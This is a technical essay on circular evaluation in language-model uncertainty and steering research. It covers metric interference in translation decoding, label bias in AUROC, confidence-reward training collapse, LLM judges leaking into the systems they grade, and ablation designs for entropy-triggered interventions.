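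The measurement could also have contradicted the claim, and for three-token phrases it did, since their entropy was about the same as that of ordinary text. But the measurement doesn't show that a model which writes supertokens still gets its answers right, which would need a separate test. Even a claim about entropy can involve double dipping if researchers choose phrases for their low entropy and then measure that entropy on the same texts.

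Few methods that intervene on uncertainty aim only to lower entropy. Lowering the temperature does that with almost no extra computation, so a method that runs extra predictions or a second model must have some other benefit. It might give more correct answers at the same entropy, or more varied ones, but showing either requires a measure other than entropy.

A second version of the objection is that confidence can stand in for correctness because the two rise together. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) seems to support this, since training models to lower the entropy of their own answers, without telling them which answers are correct, improves accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks. The paper also describes confidence and accuracy as highly correlated during training. But two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects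 the other, and the temperature example shows that confidence can rise while accuracy stays the same. The evidence that the training works is the improvement in accuracy, which is measured against correct answers that the training never used.

Accuracy needs checking too. Some initial scores for the Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters were at or near zero because the models struggled to follow instructions. Training that only taught them to format answers as the grader expected would have raised accuracy sharply without improving their reasoning. Testing the original models with a few worked examples in the prompt, to show them the expected format, would separate gains in formatting from gains in reasoning.

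## Cases in which the measure favoured the method

### Translations chosen by a metric

Machine translation offers some of the best-documented cases, because researchers in that field often have people grade translations and can compare their grades with automatic scores. Many systems write several translations of a sentence and keep one. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding keeps the translation that is most similar, on average, to all the others. If the model samples translations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, and $u(h, h')$ is a metric that scores translation $h$ against a reference translation $h'$, the program keeps

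$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h_i} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u(h_i, h_j)$$

The model's own samples replace the human reference translation that the metric normally needs. Older metrics such as BLEU and chrF count the words or characters two translations share. Newer ones such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. A simpler alternative, quality estimation (QE) decoding, scores each translation with a network that needs no reference, then keeps the best-scoring one.

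Judging a translation by the metric used to choose it is circular, so researchers often evaluated it with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this precaution in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They generated 128 translations of each passage with Gemini 1.0 Pro, in 14 language pairs. They then used each of more than a dozen metrics to choose a translation, and scored each choice with all the other metrics.

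MetricX predicts how bad the errors in a translation are, so lower scores are better. Choosing translations by MetricX reduced the average MetricX score to 0.66, from 1.58 with greedy decoding. xCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, also improved, from 82.3 to 85.5, but chrF fell from 57.2 to 50.3. A researcher who checked the result only with a second neural metric would have reported an improvement and missed the decline in chrF.

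Human raters then marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Translations chosen by a single metric were generally no better than those from greedy decoding. In four combinations of metric and language pair, raters found the chosen translations significantly worse, although they scored significantly better on other neural metrics.

In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers in Chinese that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both selected a translation that says the item is out of stock. MetricX gave this version a better score (0.26) than the greedy one (0.66), while the human rater gave them 11 and 1 penalty points respectively. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR with MetricX favours such mistakes because it compares the translations with one another and never with the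 source. If many samples contain the same fluent error, they raise one another's scores. Choosing the least uncertain continuation has a similar weakness, because a model can be consistently wrong.

Their remedy is to rank the 128 translations by several metrics and keep the one with the best average rank. Raters found the best version of this method significantly better than greedy decoding. However, only one person rated each translation, and earlier studies had found that people preferred single-metric MBR to greedy decoding. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains may have come from improved fluency, and newer models are already fluent.

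In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call the problem metric interference. Interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs, and indirect if it influences the model's training. To study direct interference, they had Tower-v2-7B, an open translation model, write 20 translations of each passage in an English-to-Chinese test. Higher scores are better throughout the table.

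| How the program chose | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |
| MBR with chrF | 87.15 | 72.78 | 86.76 | 43.45 | 43.97 |

Each metric gave its best score to the translations it had selected. Between ordinary systems, a COMET difference of more than a point normally means that people prefer the higher-scoring system over 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues consider this an overestimate when COMET has also selected the translations. In this language direction, BLEURT, another neural metric, didn't confirm COMET's improvement. In the other three directions they tested, every pair of neural metrics agreed, so a check with BLEURT would usually have missed the problem.

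The disagreement between COMET and chrF came from the roughly one third of passages for which COMET rose while chrF fell. The two scores moved in the same direction for about 63% of passages. A comparison of COMET with human ratings on data from the following year showed the same kind of distortion.

Interference did less harm when it was indirect, through the choice of training data. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by a metric. On each metric, the copy trained on that metric's selection again scored highest. But filtering the data also improved most of the other scores, including those that count words shared with a reference translation. The filters therefore probably did improve the translations, although the scores can't show which filter was best.

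One correction for interference uses a regression to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics. The regression is fitted only on translations chosen without COMET, and its predictions replace the COMET scores of systems that do use COMET. On human-rated translations from 2024, the corrected scores ranked systems more accurately than leading metrics did for most language pairs. The correction still depends on the other metrics, so it would not remove an error that all of them share.

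### Long answers that count as wrong

An uncertainty signal can also seem better at detecting mistakes than it is if it shares an error with the method used to grade answers. To compute a signal's AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right, and they usually have software decide. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the software misjudges answers.

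Random mistakes do limited damage. Suppose that a share $a$ of the answers labelled right are actually wrong, that a share $b$ of those labelled wrong are actually right, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the signal. If the true AUROC is $A$, the expected measured value is

$$\frac{1}{2} + (1 - a - b)\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 0.1, a signal with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Both estimates are too low, but the better signal still ranks higher.

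The ranking can change if the same factor affects both the signal and the labelling mistakes. Santilli and colleagues prove that any such shared bias systematically distorts AUROC, and their main example is length. A common uncertainty signal is the probability of the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has 0.12. The longer answer counts as more uncertain even though the model was equally sure of every token.

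ROUGE-L, a common way to label answers, finds the longest series of words that an answer and a reference share in the same order. Its F1 version is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words in that series and the share of the reference's words in it. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29. Researchers often label an answer wrong if it scores below 0.5.

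ROUGE-L therefore labels the full sentence wrong although it is correct, and sequence probability assigns it high uncertainty, so the signal gets credit for detecting an error. In an extreme case where every answer is correct, but half are single words and the rest are full sentences, a signal that measured only length could have an AUROC of 1 even though there were no errors to detect.

Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of labels matters by comparing eight uncertainty methods across four models, four question-answering datasets and seven ways of labelling answers for correctness. They also tested answer length as an uncertainty signal. Length was competitive with the uncertainty methods when the labels were based on shared words or the similarity of text embeddings, but it ranked last when another language model labelled the answers. The relative ranking of sequence probability,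 perplexity and trained classifiers also changed with the labels.

Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers to find out which labels to trust. Labels from language models agreed best with the human ones. They therefore recommend using a language model as the judge and checking it against people on each new task. They warn that bias could return if the same model provides both the labels and the uncertainty signal. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores the answer's length avoids this particular bias, but a model could inflate its score by listing several possible answers.

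### Training a model on its own confidence

Some training methods reward a model for being confident in its answers. Each update changes the model whose confidence serves as the reward, so confidence can become a less reliable indicator of correctness as training continues. In the experiments of *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, confidence and correctness rose together, and their correlation was highest when confidence was measured over the last few tokens of the response. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, lowering entropy is useful only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question.

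Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, tracked confidence and accuracy separately for much of this training. They studied Intuitor, a method that rewards a model for its average self-certainty. At each token, self-certainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the next-token distribution:

$$c_t = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \ln\big(|V|\,p_t(v)\big)$$

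*No Free Lunch* (2025) groups self-certainty with entropy because both measure how concentrated the distribution is, but the two are not interchangeable. Entropy weights each token by its probability, while self-certainty weights all tokens equally, so very unlikely tokens strongly affect it. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.498, 0.001 and 0.001 give a higher value, 2.42, although the model is almost evenly split between two tokens. Training could therefore raise self-certainty by making unlikely tokens even less likely, without making the model surer of its choice.

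Intuitor at first improved accuracy on the training problems for all three models in the study, but accuracy then fell. Lu and colleagues report that, for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy on separate competition problems from the MATH dataset dropped to zero while self-certainty increased. Someone monitoring only self-certainty would have kept training until the model could no longer solve any of these problems.

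*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), the paper that proposed Intuitor, found an even faster collapse when the model was rewarded for low entropy. After a few updates, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the same character for every prompt. This output is useless but earns a nearly perfect reward. The paper describes self-certainty as more robust than entropy, but later results from Lu and colleagues show that self-certainty can also fail. A random reward severely harmed the model, so Intuitor's early gains came from something in its reward.

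Lu and colleagues also measured average accuracy on 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science. Selective Internal Feedback (SIF) is their own method.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.0% | 39.2% | 24.7% |
| Intuitor, best checkpoint | 34.5% | 43.5% | 24.9% |
| SIF, final checkpoint | 39.2% | 45.3% | 26.2% |
| Training on correct answers | 36.1% | 43.8% | 27.6% |

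The scores for Intuitor come from the saved version of each model that did best on validation problems. Picking that version requires correct answers, which the training was supposed to do without, so the scores show what Intuitor can achieve when correct answers are used to decide when to stop training.

SIF is meant to make the reward harder to earn. It sorts each response's tokens from most to least self-certain and averages the values within several windows across that ranking. One response beats another if it has the higher average in enough of these windows, and it earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses to the same problem. A response with a few extremely certain tokens and many uncertain ones therefore gains less than it would from a simple average.

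An earlier test suggested that this might help. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of the tokens improved accuracy quickly, but accuracy then fell steeply, while rewarding the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain. SIF's final models also kept most of their improvement. For both Qwen models, SIF outperformed training on correct answers, which suggests that the settings for that training could have been better. All these comparisons use accuracy, so they would have shown whether confidence had risen without making the answers more accurate.

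According to the survey, lowering entropy can also lead models to omit transition words. Wang and colleagues found high entropy at words such as "however" and "wait", where reasoning often changes direction. A reward for low entropy directly discourages these words, even when changing direction would have led to the right answer.

### Perplexity that the decoder sets

Training on confidence can collapse because the reward has no limit. A decoder can also hold uncertainty at a chosen level, in which case measuring it afterwards mostly confirms the setting. *Mirostat* (2020) describes a decoding method with a target $\tau$ for the average surprisal. At each step, the program removes every token whose surprisal is above a limit $\mu$, samples from the rest, and adjusts the limit:

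$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t - \eta\,(s_t - \tau)$$

The limit becomes stricter when the chosen token is more surprising than the target, and looser when it is less surprising. The threshold that adjusts itself to a budget uses the same kind of feedback, which here keeps the average surprisal of a long text close to the target. With a target of 1.10 nats, $\eta = 0.1$ and a text of 1,000 tokens, the average surprisal is within 0.02 nats of the target if the limit ends 2 nats from where it started. The perplexity is then between 2.94 and 3.06, regardless of the text's topic or quality. A target of 0.69 nats would lower the perplexity to about 2.

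Researchers sometimes use perplexity to score fluency, but anyone could then make Mirostat beat another decoder by choosing a lower target. Repetition can also lower perplexity, since a phrase becomes easy to predict once the model has written it several times. The Mirostat paper uses perplexity to check whether the controller reaches its target, which is a fair use, and measures repetition separately by counting repeated sequences of words.

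Two versions of the algorithm performed almost identically on both perplexity and repetition. A third version, which adjusts the limit using the average surprisal of all the text so far instead of that of the latest token, controlled perplexity poorly and produced more repetition.

### Judges inside the systems they grade

When no simple score is adequate, researchers often have a language model grade the output. The grades are much less useful if the system under test has already used the same judge. In a translation experiment by Pombal and colleagues, MBR chose translations from Chinese to English by the grades of Prometheus, a language model trained as a judge. The average Prometheus grade rose from 3.54 to 4.06, but the COMET score fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF fell from 49.80 to 46.99.

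Dietz and colleagues measured the effect on the ranking of whole systems. They used the results of 60 search systems from a 2024 public evaluation in which both human assessors and UMBRELA, a program built on a language model, had graded the documents. The two sets of grades disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs of systems. When Dietz and colleagues reordered each system's documents by UMBRELA's grades, as a developer might do to improve a search engine, the disagreement rose to 18%. Kendall's tau, which ranges from −1 (the rankings disagree on every pair) to 1 (they agree on every pair), fell from 0.84 to 0.63.

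For the top 20 reordered systems, tau was only 0.44. Circularity probably explains part of that, but good systems are harder to rank even without it. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on grading reports automatically, describes an earlier analysis without reordering in which tau fell from 0.89 for 75 systems to 0.51 for the top 20. The fall from 0.84 to 0.63 is better evidence of circularity because it compares the same 60 systems before and after reordering.

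Reordering the results was a simulation, but one team had already built a language model judge into the system it submitted. That system scored 0.81 when judged by UMBRELA and 0.63 when judged by human assessors. A leak can also be accidental. According to *DoGMaTiQ*, using the same language model or similar prompts for the system and the evaluation is enough to cause one. *DoGMaTiQ* uses different model families for the two to guard against this.

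Human assessors are a stronger safeguard if they work independently. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to agree with it, even when it was clearly wrong. They suggest planting false labels to check whether assessors are paying attention. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that even having people assess examples without seeing automatic scores is not an adequate remedy. It proposes a method in which people identify the pieces of information a good answer should contain, known as nuggets, and the language model only looks for statements with the same meaning in the responses.

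### Steering at high temperature

Atkinson (2026), in *Tethered Reasoning*, evaluates a token-level trigger by several measures, and some of his claims have better support than others. His system, Helix, is meant to keep text accurate and coherent at high temperatures. Its signal combines token entropy with a distance in activation space:

$$\text{UTS} = \beta(T)\left(1 - \frac{H}{\ln|V|}\right) + \big(1-\beta(T)\big)\,e^{-D/D_{\text{ref}}}$$

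Here $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the current hidden state and the average state over a set of factual prompts. It gives more weight to deviations in directions where the states normally vary little. The weight $\beta$ is 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.05 at a temperature of 3, so entropy dominates at low temperatures and distance at high ones. When the score falls below a threshold, the program lowers the logit of the top-ranked token, which makes the alternatives more likely.

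The model was a 4-bit version of IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small, which has 32 billion parameters and uses about 9 billion for each token. At temperature 1, it solved 88.07% of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems without steering and 91.80% with steering, a gain of 49 problems. Accuracy is independent of the signal, since raising the UTS does not by itself make an answer right. The difference is also about three standard errors, so this supports the claim that Helix helped on these problems. The factual prompts included GSM8K training problems, which isn't circular because the test problems are different, but it may make the gain larger than it would be in an unrelated subject.

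Atkinson claims more broadly that steering prevents a collapse at high temperatures. With Helix, accuracy on GSM8K fell only from 91.65% at a temperature of 0.5 to 88.84% at 3. The measure is again independent, but Atkinson reports an unsteered GSM8K result only at a temperature of 1. Atkinson also credits Granite's design with keeping the model coherent at a temperature of 3, so the model may have done nearly as well without steering.

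Without Helix, the compressed model scored 88.07% and the uncompressed model 87.27%, so compression caused no loss of accuracy on this benchmark. Helix's score of 91.80% therefore does not support the further claim that it recovers accuracy lost through compression.

To avoid circular evaluation, Atkinson measured coherence as perplexity under a different model, Llama-3-8B, which kept Helix's own score out of the measurement. Average perplexity was 7.1 at a temperature of 0.5 and 8.2 at 2.5. This is reasonable evidence that the text stayed predictable, but not that it was true. Without a score for unsteered text, we also can't tell how much Helix contributed.

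The claims about creativity are the weakest. Atkinson reports 30 distinct song ideas from 11 temperatures, more than three times as many as from a single temperature. But each temperature produced only about three ideas, so a fair comparison would query one temperature 11 times. Atkinson describes these findings as preliminary.

The UTS is a weighted average of two terms that can't exceed 1, so it can't exceed 1 either. Yet the paper's benchmark tables report average scores of about 1.6, so the program must compute something different from the published formula. The accuracy figures don't depend on the formula, but they aren't evidence that this particular combination of entropy and distance is a good trigger. Outside researchers can't easily check, because Atkinson, who owns the company behind Helix and holds the patent, has not released the main code.

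### An entropy indicator checked against judges

Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, use entropy for a different purpose. They ask whether it can predict if a steering vector will work. They steered Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards nine concepts, such as anger, London and weddings, and had them continue the words "I think" for 30 tokens. Their indicator averages the effective number of candidates over the tokens:

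$$\bar{B} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{H_t}$$

In this formula, $T$ is the number of tokens. Jafari and colleagues expected good steering to preserve or increase the formula's value, and bad steering to make the distribution collapse. They also used KL divergence to measure whether steering moved the model's predictions closer to words associated with the concept.

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each graded every text for how well it expressed the concept and how coherent it was. Jafari and colleagues multiplied each model's two grades together and trained a regression model to predict the product from the entropy and KL measurements and the steering strength. The regression explained 47% of the variation in the product for GPT-4o-mini's grades and 54% for Gemini's on settings not used in training.

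The judges saw only the text, so the evaluation doesn't use entropy to judge an entropy-based method. They largely agreed about which settings worked, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78 over 72 settings. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was only 0.23 on the raw scores because Gemini generally gave higher scores, but it rose to 0.85 after the researchers standardised each judge's scores.

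Judges can agree and still be wrong, and no people graded the texts. If both judges favoured predictable text, the regression would look more successful than it was.

The regression also doesn't isolate what entropy contributes, because one of its inputs is the steering strength. Strength alone might predict the score fairly well, since very weak steering doesn't express the concept and very strong steering damages the text. Jafari and colleagues don't report how well the regression predicts the score from strength alone. They do show that entropy can be insufficient. In two settings with almost identical entropy curves, the scores were 0.22 and 0.11, and only the KL measurements differed clearly.

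They also conclude that internal signals can predict success before the model has finished writing. The experiment didn't test this, because the regression used measurements from all 30 tokens of each text. A test of early prediction would use only the first few tokens and compare the forecast with the judges' grades for the complete text.

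## Experiments that separate the trigger from the rest of the method

When a method that intervenes at uncertain tokens beats the unmodified model, the trigger may not be the cause. The same intervention might have helped at any token, or the extra computation might have helped wherever the program used it. Testing the trigger requires an experiment that changes which tokens receive the intervention and keeps everything else the same.

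### The comparisons that isolate a trigger

The outcome measure must be independent of the uncertainty signal, because it is circular to judge a method by a quantity that it changes whether or not the answers improve. Researchers can also test a measure before relying on it. Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, study a business-analysis agent in daily use and reject any metric that improves when the agent's work gets worse. The share of users who came back within seven days failed this test because it was 79.1% after a failure and 60.4% otherwise, apparently because users returned to repeat the failed request. A similar check on the outcome measure for a trigger would be to damage some answers on purpose, or lower the temperature, and see whether the score goes up.

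With a sound measure, the most useful comparison is with a random trigger that applies the same intervention at the same rate. Let $A_0$ be the accuracy without intervention, $A_R$ the accuracy with the random trigger and $A_H$ the accuracy with the entropy trigger. Then

$$A_H - A_0 = (A_R - A_0) + (A_H - A_R)$$

Here $A_R - A_0$ is the gain from intervening at all, and $A_H - A_R$ is the gain from choosing the tokens by entropy. The split differs greatly between methods. When Shen and colleagues had a larger model supply some of the tokens, choosing them at random gave about 10% of the total gain. When He and colleagues restarted solutions to AMC problems, random restarts gave about 90% of the total gain.

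The random trigger should fire as often as the entropy trigger on each problem, not just on average. Entropy triggers fire more on hard problems, so a random trigger that matches only the overall rate would shift interventions from hard problems to easy ones. The comparison would then mix the effect of choosing which problems to intervene on with the effect of choosing which tokens. One way to avoid this is to count the interventions in each triggered solution and apply the same number at random positions in a new solution to the same problem. Several random draws give a steadier baseline than one.

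Comparing the triggered method with a version that intervenes at every token shows whether it helps to leave some tokens alone. The second version includes all the tokens the trigger would have picked, so if it scores lower, the additional interventions probably made the output worse.

Reversing one part of the method can test either the trigger or the edit. Yang and colleagues tested the trigger in one run of MTI by intervening only where entropy was low. To test a steering vector, researchers can steer in the opposite direction at the same tokens. If that helps just as much, the gain may come simply from disturbing the model at tokens where it is uncertain, whatever the direction.

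The methods should also use equal computation. This hardly matters when the intervention adds a vector to a hidden state, which takes very little computation. When the intervention branches, restarts or calls another model, the baseline should get the same number of generated tokens or the same running time.

Accuracy doesn't show how many answers a method fixed and how many it broke. A gain of 2 points on 500 problems could mean that it fixed 10 and broke none, or that it fixed 60 and broke 50. If a method were equally likely to fix and to break an answer, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would have a probability of 0.002, and one at least as uneven as 60 to 50 would have a probability of 0.39. These counts are easiest to interpret with greedy decoding, where the unmodified model gives the same answer each time. With sampling, answers change from run to run even without an intervention,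 so researchers need several runs of each problem.

### One steering vector, several triggers

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues steered two open base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, towards less toxic text, towards fear or towards sadness. For each model and target, they varied only the trigger and kept the steering vector, layer and strength the same.

They built the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They chose the ten features whose average activity increased most between neutral texts and texts showing the behaviour, added up their directions, and rescaled the sum to length one.

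One entropy trigger fired at tokens where the preceding distribution had high entropy, and another fired when entropy rose from one token to the next. The random trigger fired at each token with a fixed probability. Eshraghi and colleagues' own triggers use alignment, the dot product $s_t = \langle h_t, u \rangle$ of the hidden state $h_t$ and the desired direction $u$. The simpler trigger, CFP, steers whenever alignment is below a threshold.

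The other, CLABS, also takes account of recent tokens. If $\hat{s}_t$ is the alignment in standard deviations from its usual value, CLABS computes a shortfall $e_t$, a running average $\bar{e}_t$ and a probability of steering $q_t$:

$$e_t = 0.75 - \hat{s}_t, \qquad \bar{e}_t = 0.8\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t, \qquad q_t = q_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar{e}_t$$

The program limits $q_t$ to the range from 0 to 1. A single badly aligned token raises the probability briefly, while a run of them raises it further.

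Eshraghi and colleagues tuned each trigger to its budget on separate prompts, with steering on, because tuning on unsteered text would have led to fewer interventions than the budget allowed. In the test, the share of steered tokens stayed within four percentage points of the budget for every trigger.

The outcome was the change in a classifier's score for the generated text relative to the same model without steering. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS produced two to three times as much change as the entropy and random triggers, and the entropy triggers did worst. The differences necessarily shrank as the budget grew, because any two triggers that each fire at 90% of tokens agree on at least 80% of them. On the emotion targets, CLABS reached 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them.

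A separate experiment gives exact figures for reducing toxicity in Gemma at a budget of 50%. Steering at random with a constant probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12, while CLABS lowered it by 0.24, or by 0.21 without the running average. The running average may have added little, since the standard deviation was 0.02 for both versions. Most of the improvement over random steering came from the alignment of the current token.

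The one-token lag put the entropy triggers at a disadvantage in this comparison. The random trigger has no lag and also did badly, so timing can't explain all of the alignment triggers' lead. Running CFP one token late would show how much of its lead over the entropy triggers comes from timing.

Steering the same number of tokens also doesn't guarantee the same amount of steering. After each edit, the program limits the component of the hidden state along the vector to between 0 and 40. The push towards fear in Gemma has a strength of 30, so a token whose component is 5 gets the full push, but a token at 25 moves by only 15 (ignoring a further step that restores the state's original length). CFP picks tokens with low components, so some of its advantage may come from larger edits.

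*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) treats the number of edited tokens as a measure of an edit's size, which may be a poor guide to how much behaviour the edit could affect. In the paper's simulation of a policy with 24 components, the share of the policy's traffic that passed through the altered region predicted faults better than the share of the component that had changed. For steering, researchers could report the total distance by which each trigger moved the hidden states, along with the number of tokens edited.

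### Who scored the outcome

In *Right Token, Right Time*, the steering vectors and the outcome measure apparently depend on the same classifier. According to the appendix, Eshraghi and colleagues collected texts expressing fear or sadness by scoring candidates with "the emotion classifier" and keeping those with a probability above 0.9. The only emotion classifier they name is the one that scores the outcome.

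If so, the vector points towards whatever this classifier labels as fear, including its mistakes. In one example, both alignment triggers continued the prompt "Let's be friends!!" with text that begins "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear'". A classifier might label this as fearful because it contains the word "fear", even if a reader would not.

All the triggers used the same vector, so the overlap inflates all their scores to some extent. It could still favour the alignment triggers, which choose tokens by their position along that vector and may move them further. The toxicity results avoid this overlap because the texts were selected using scores that came with the dataset and a different classifier judged the output. The alignment triggers still did better. The ranking of the triggers therefore probably doesn't depend on the overlap, but the size of the change in fear and sadness might.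 A second emotion classifier or human raters could settle this.

Eshraghi and colleagues also tested whether steered models still follow instructions. They generated answers to 200 requests from AlpacaEval, with three random seeds, and asked GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare each steered answer with an unsteered one. They told both judges to consider only quality and ignore tone and safety. The table shows how often each judge preferred the steered answer when Gemma was steered away from toxicity, with GPT-5-mini's figure first.

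| Trigger | 20% budget | 50% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High entropy | 58.6% / 56.7% | 54.0% / 54.0% | 47.1% / 49.2% |
| Random | 51.0% / 53.2% | 50.1% / 52.3% | 43.5% / 48.5% |
| CFP | 53.0% / 56.4% | 57.1% / 56.4% | 52.2% / 53.8% |
| CLABS | 52.5% / 56.4% | 56.2% / 55.6% | 51.0% / 52.6% |

Steering every token gave win rates of 43.2% and 44.9%. The entropy trigger had the highest win rate in the table, 58.6%, but changed toxicity very little at small budgets. Eshraghi and colleagues call it "a light touch". Evaluations of steering need both measures, because the win rate alone could make entropy look like the best trigger, while the classifier's score alone would miss the damage from steering many tokens.

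Light steering is only part of the explanation. An edit with no effect on quality would have a win rate of 50%, and the random trigger came close to that with the same judge and budget. The entropy trigger reached 57.2%, the highest win rate on Llama at this budget with GPT-5-mini as the judge. Steering at uncertain tokens seems to have improved these answers according to that judge, though it had little effect on toxicity. But the entropy and alignment triggers scored almost the same when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge, and the advantage over random steering disappeared when the models were steered towards fear or sadness.

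### Steering where the model hesitates

HEST, the method from Zhang and colleagues that reruns a position with an edited hidden state, uses entropy to select which positions to steer. Entropy is also the only label used to train the network that sets the steering direction.

To train this network, called a probe, they recorded hidden states and token entropies while a model solved 100 training problems with greedy decoding. The probe places each state at a point $z$ inside a ball with hyperbolic geometry, in which distances grow without limit towards the edge. Zhang and colleagues chose this geometry because tree-like structures fit into it with little distortion, and they regard a solution as a tree that branches at uncertain tokens. The probe learns a curvature $c$ and a point $\xi$ on the edge of the rescaled ball, and each state gets the score

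$$s(z) = \ln\frac{\|\xi - \sqrt{c}\,z\|^2}{1 - c\|z\|^2}$$

This score falls as a point moves along the shortest path towards $\xi$. In training, whenever the entropies of two states differ by more than 0.3 nats, one loss term penalizes the probe unless the more confident state has a clearly lower score. A second term keeps states from the same passage close together.

During generation, the program checks whether entropy exceeds a threshold (1 nat for the smallest model). If so, it moves the state's point a distance $t = 0.5$ along the path towards $\xi$. It then finds a change in the hidden state that would have the same effect and recomputes the position. A typical edit is about 6% as long as the state.

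Zhang and colleagues prove that such a step lowers the score by $\sqrt{c}\,t$ wherever it starts. With the learned curvature of 0.74, the predicted drop is 0.43, and the measured drops matched it to three decimal places. The score would be a circular outcome measure because it falls equally whether an edit fixes an answer or breaks one, so they counted correct final answers. This avoids the circularity even though both the trigger and the probe depend on entropy.

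HEST's main baseline is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds one fixed vector at every token. CAA did much worse than HEST, fixing 205 answers and breaking 369 across six combinations of model and benchmark. But CAA's vector is about five times as large as HEST's edit, so this comparison changes which tokens are edited, the direction of the edit and its size all at once.

Each ablation changes one thing at a time. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, where the unmodified model solves 74.2% of the 500 problems. All the edits are similar in size.

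| Version | Tokens steered (median) | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEST | 1.1% | 16 | 7 | 76.0% |
| Every token | 100% | 20 | 21 | 74.0% |
| Starts of reasoning steps | 1.4% | 5 | 7 | 73.8% |
| Opposite direction | 1.1% | 9 | 7 | 74.6% |
| One fixed direction | 1.1% | 13 | 4 | 76.0% |
| Probe in ordinary flat space | 1.1% | 10 | 14 | 73.4% |

Editing every token fixed four more wrong answers than HEST did, but it also made three times as many correct answers wrong. The trigger's advantage thus comes from preserving correct answers, which the accuracies alone would not show.

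The counts compare each version with the unmodified model, so they don't directly test HEST against editing every token. If the two versions fixed and broke different problems, only HEST solved 37 problems and only the every-token version solved 27, which gives p = 0.26. If their changes overlapped as much as possible, the counts would be 14 and 4, and p = 0.03. The published totals are consistent with both cases, but a list of the problems each version solved would show how much they overlapped.

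Zhang and colleagues don't report a random trigger. Their closest comparison is editing the start of each reasoning step, which involves about as many tokens as the entropy trigger. Only 8.2% of the high-entropy tokens are at step starts, and editing there didn't help. But step starts are a special kind of token, so a random trigger would show more directly what entropy contributes.

Reversing the direction almost removed the gain but did no harm, so disturbing the model at uncertain tokens was not enough. A fixed direction, however, worked as well as the probe's on this benchmark. The fixed direction was the average state at confident tokens minus the average at uncertain ones, scaled down to the size of HEST's edits. On GSM8K, the probe did slightly better. Over both benchmarks, only the probe was right on 39 problems and only the fixed direction on 33, a difference that chance could easily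 produce (p = 0.56). A few small edits at uncertain tokens may therefore account for most of the gain, with little help from the hyperbolic geometry.

The flat-space (Euclidean) probe provides the strongest evidence for the geometry. Zhang and colleagues trained it in the same way as the hyperbolic probe, and it ranked 89.5% of held-out pairs of states correctly by entropy, compared with 88.0% for the hyperbolic one. The Euclidean probe also lowered its own score by the intended amount, yet accuracy fell to 73.4%. HEST was right on 23 problems that the Euclidean version got wrong, and wrong on 10 that it got right (p = 0.035). Choosing the probe that best predicted entropy would therefore have selected the one that reduced accuracy.

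This comparison uses only one trained probe of each kind. It also somewhat favours HEST, because Zhang and colleagues chose HEST's step length using the same test problems, then set the Euclidean probe's step to produce edits of equal size.

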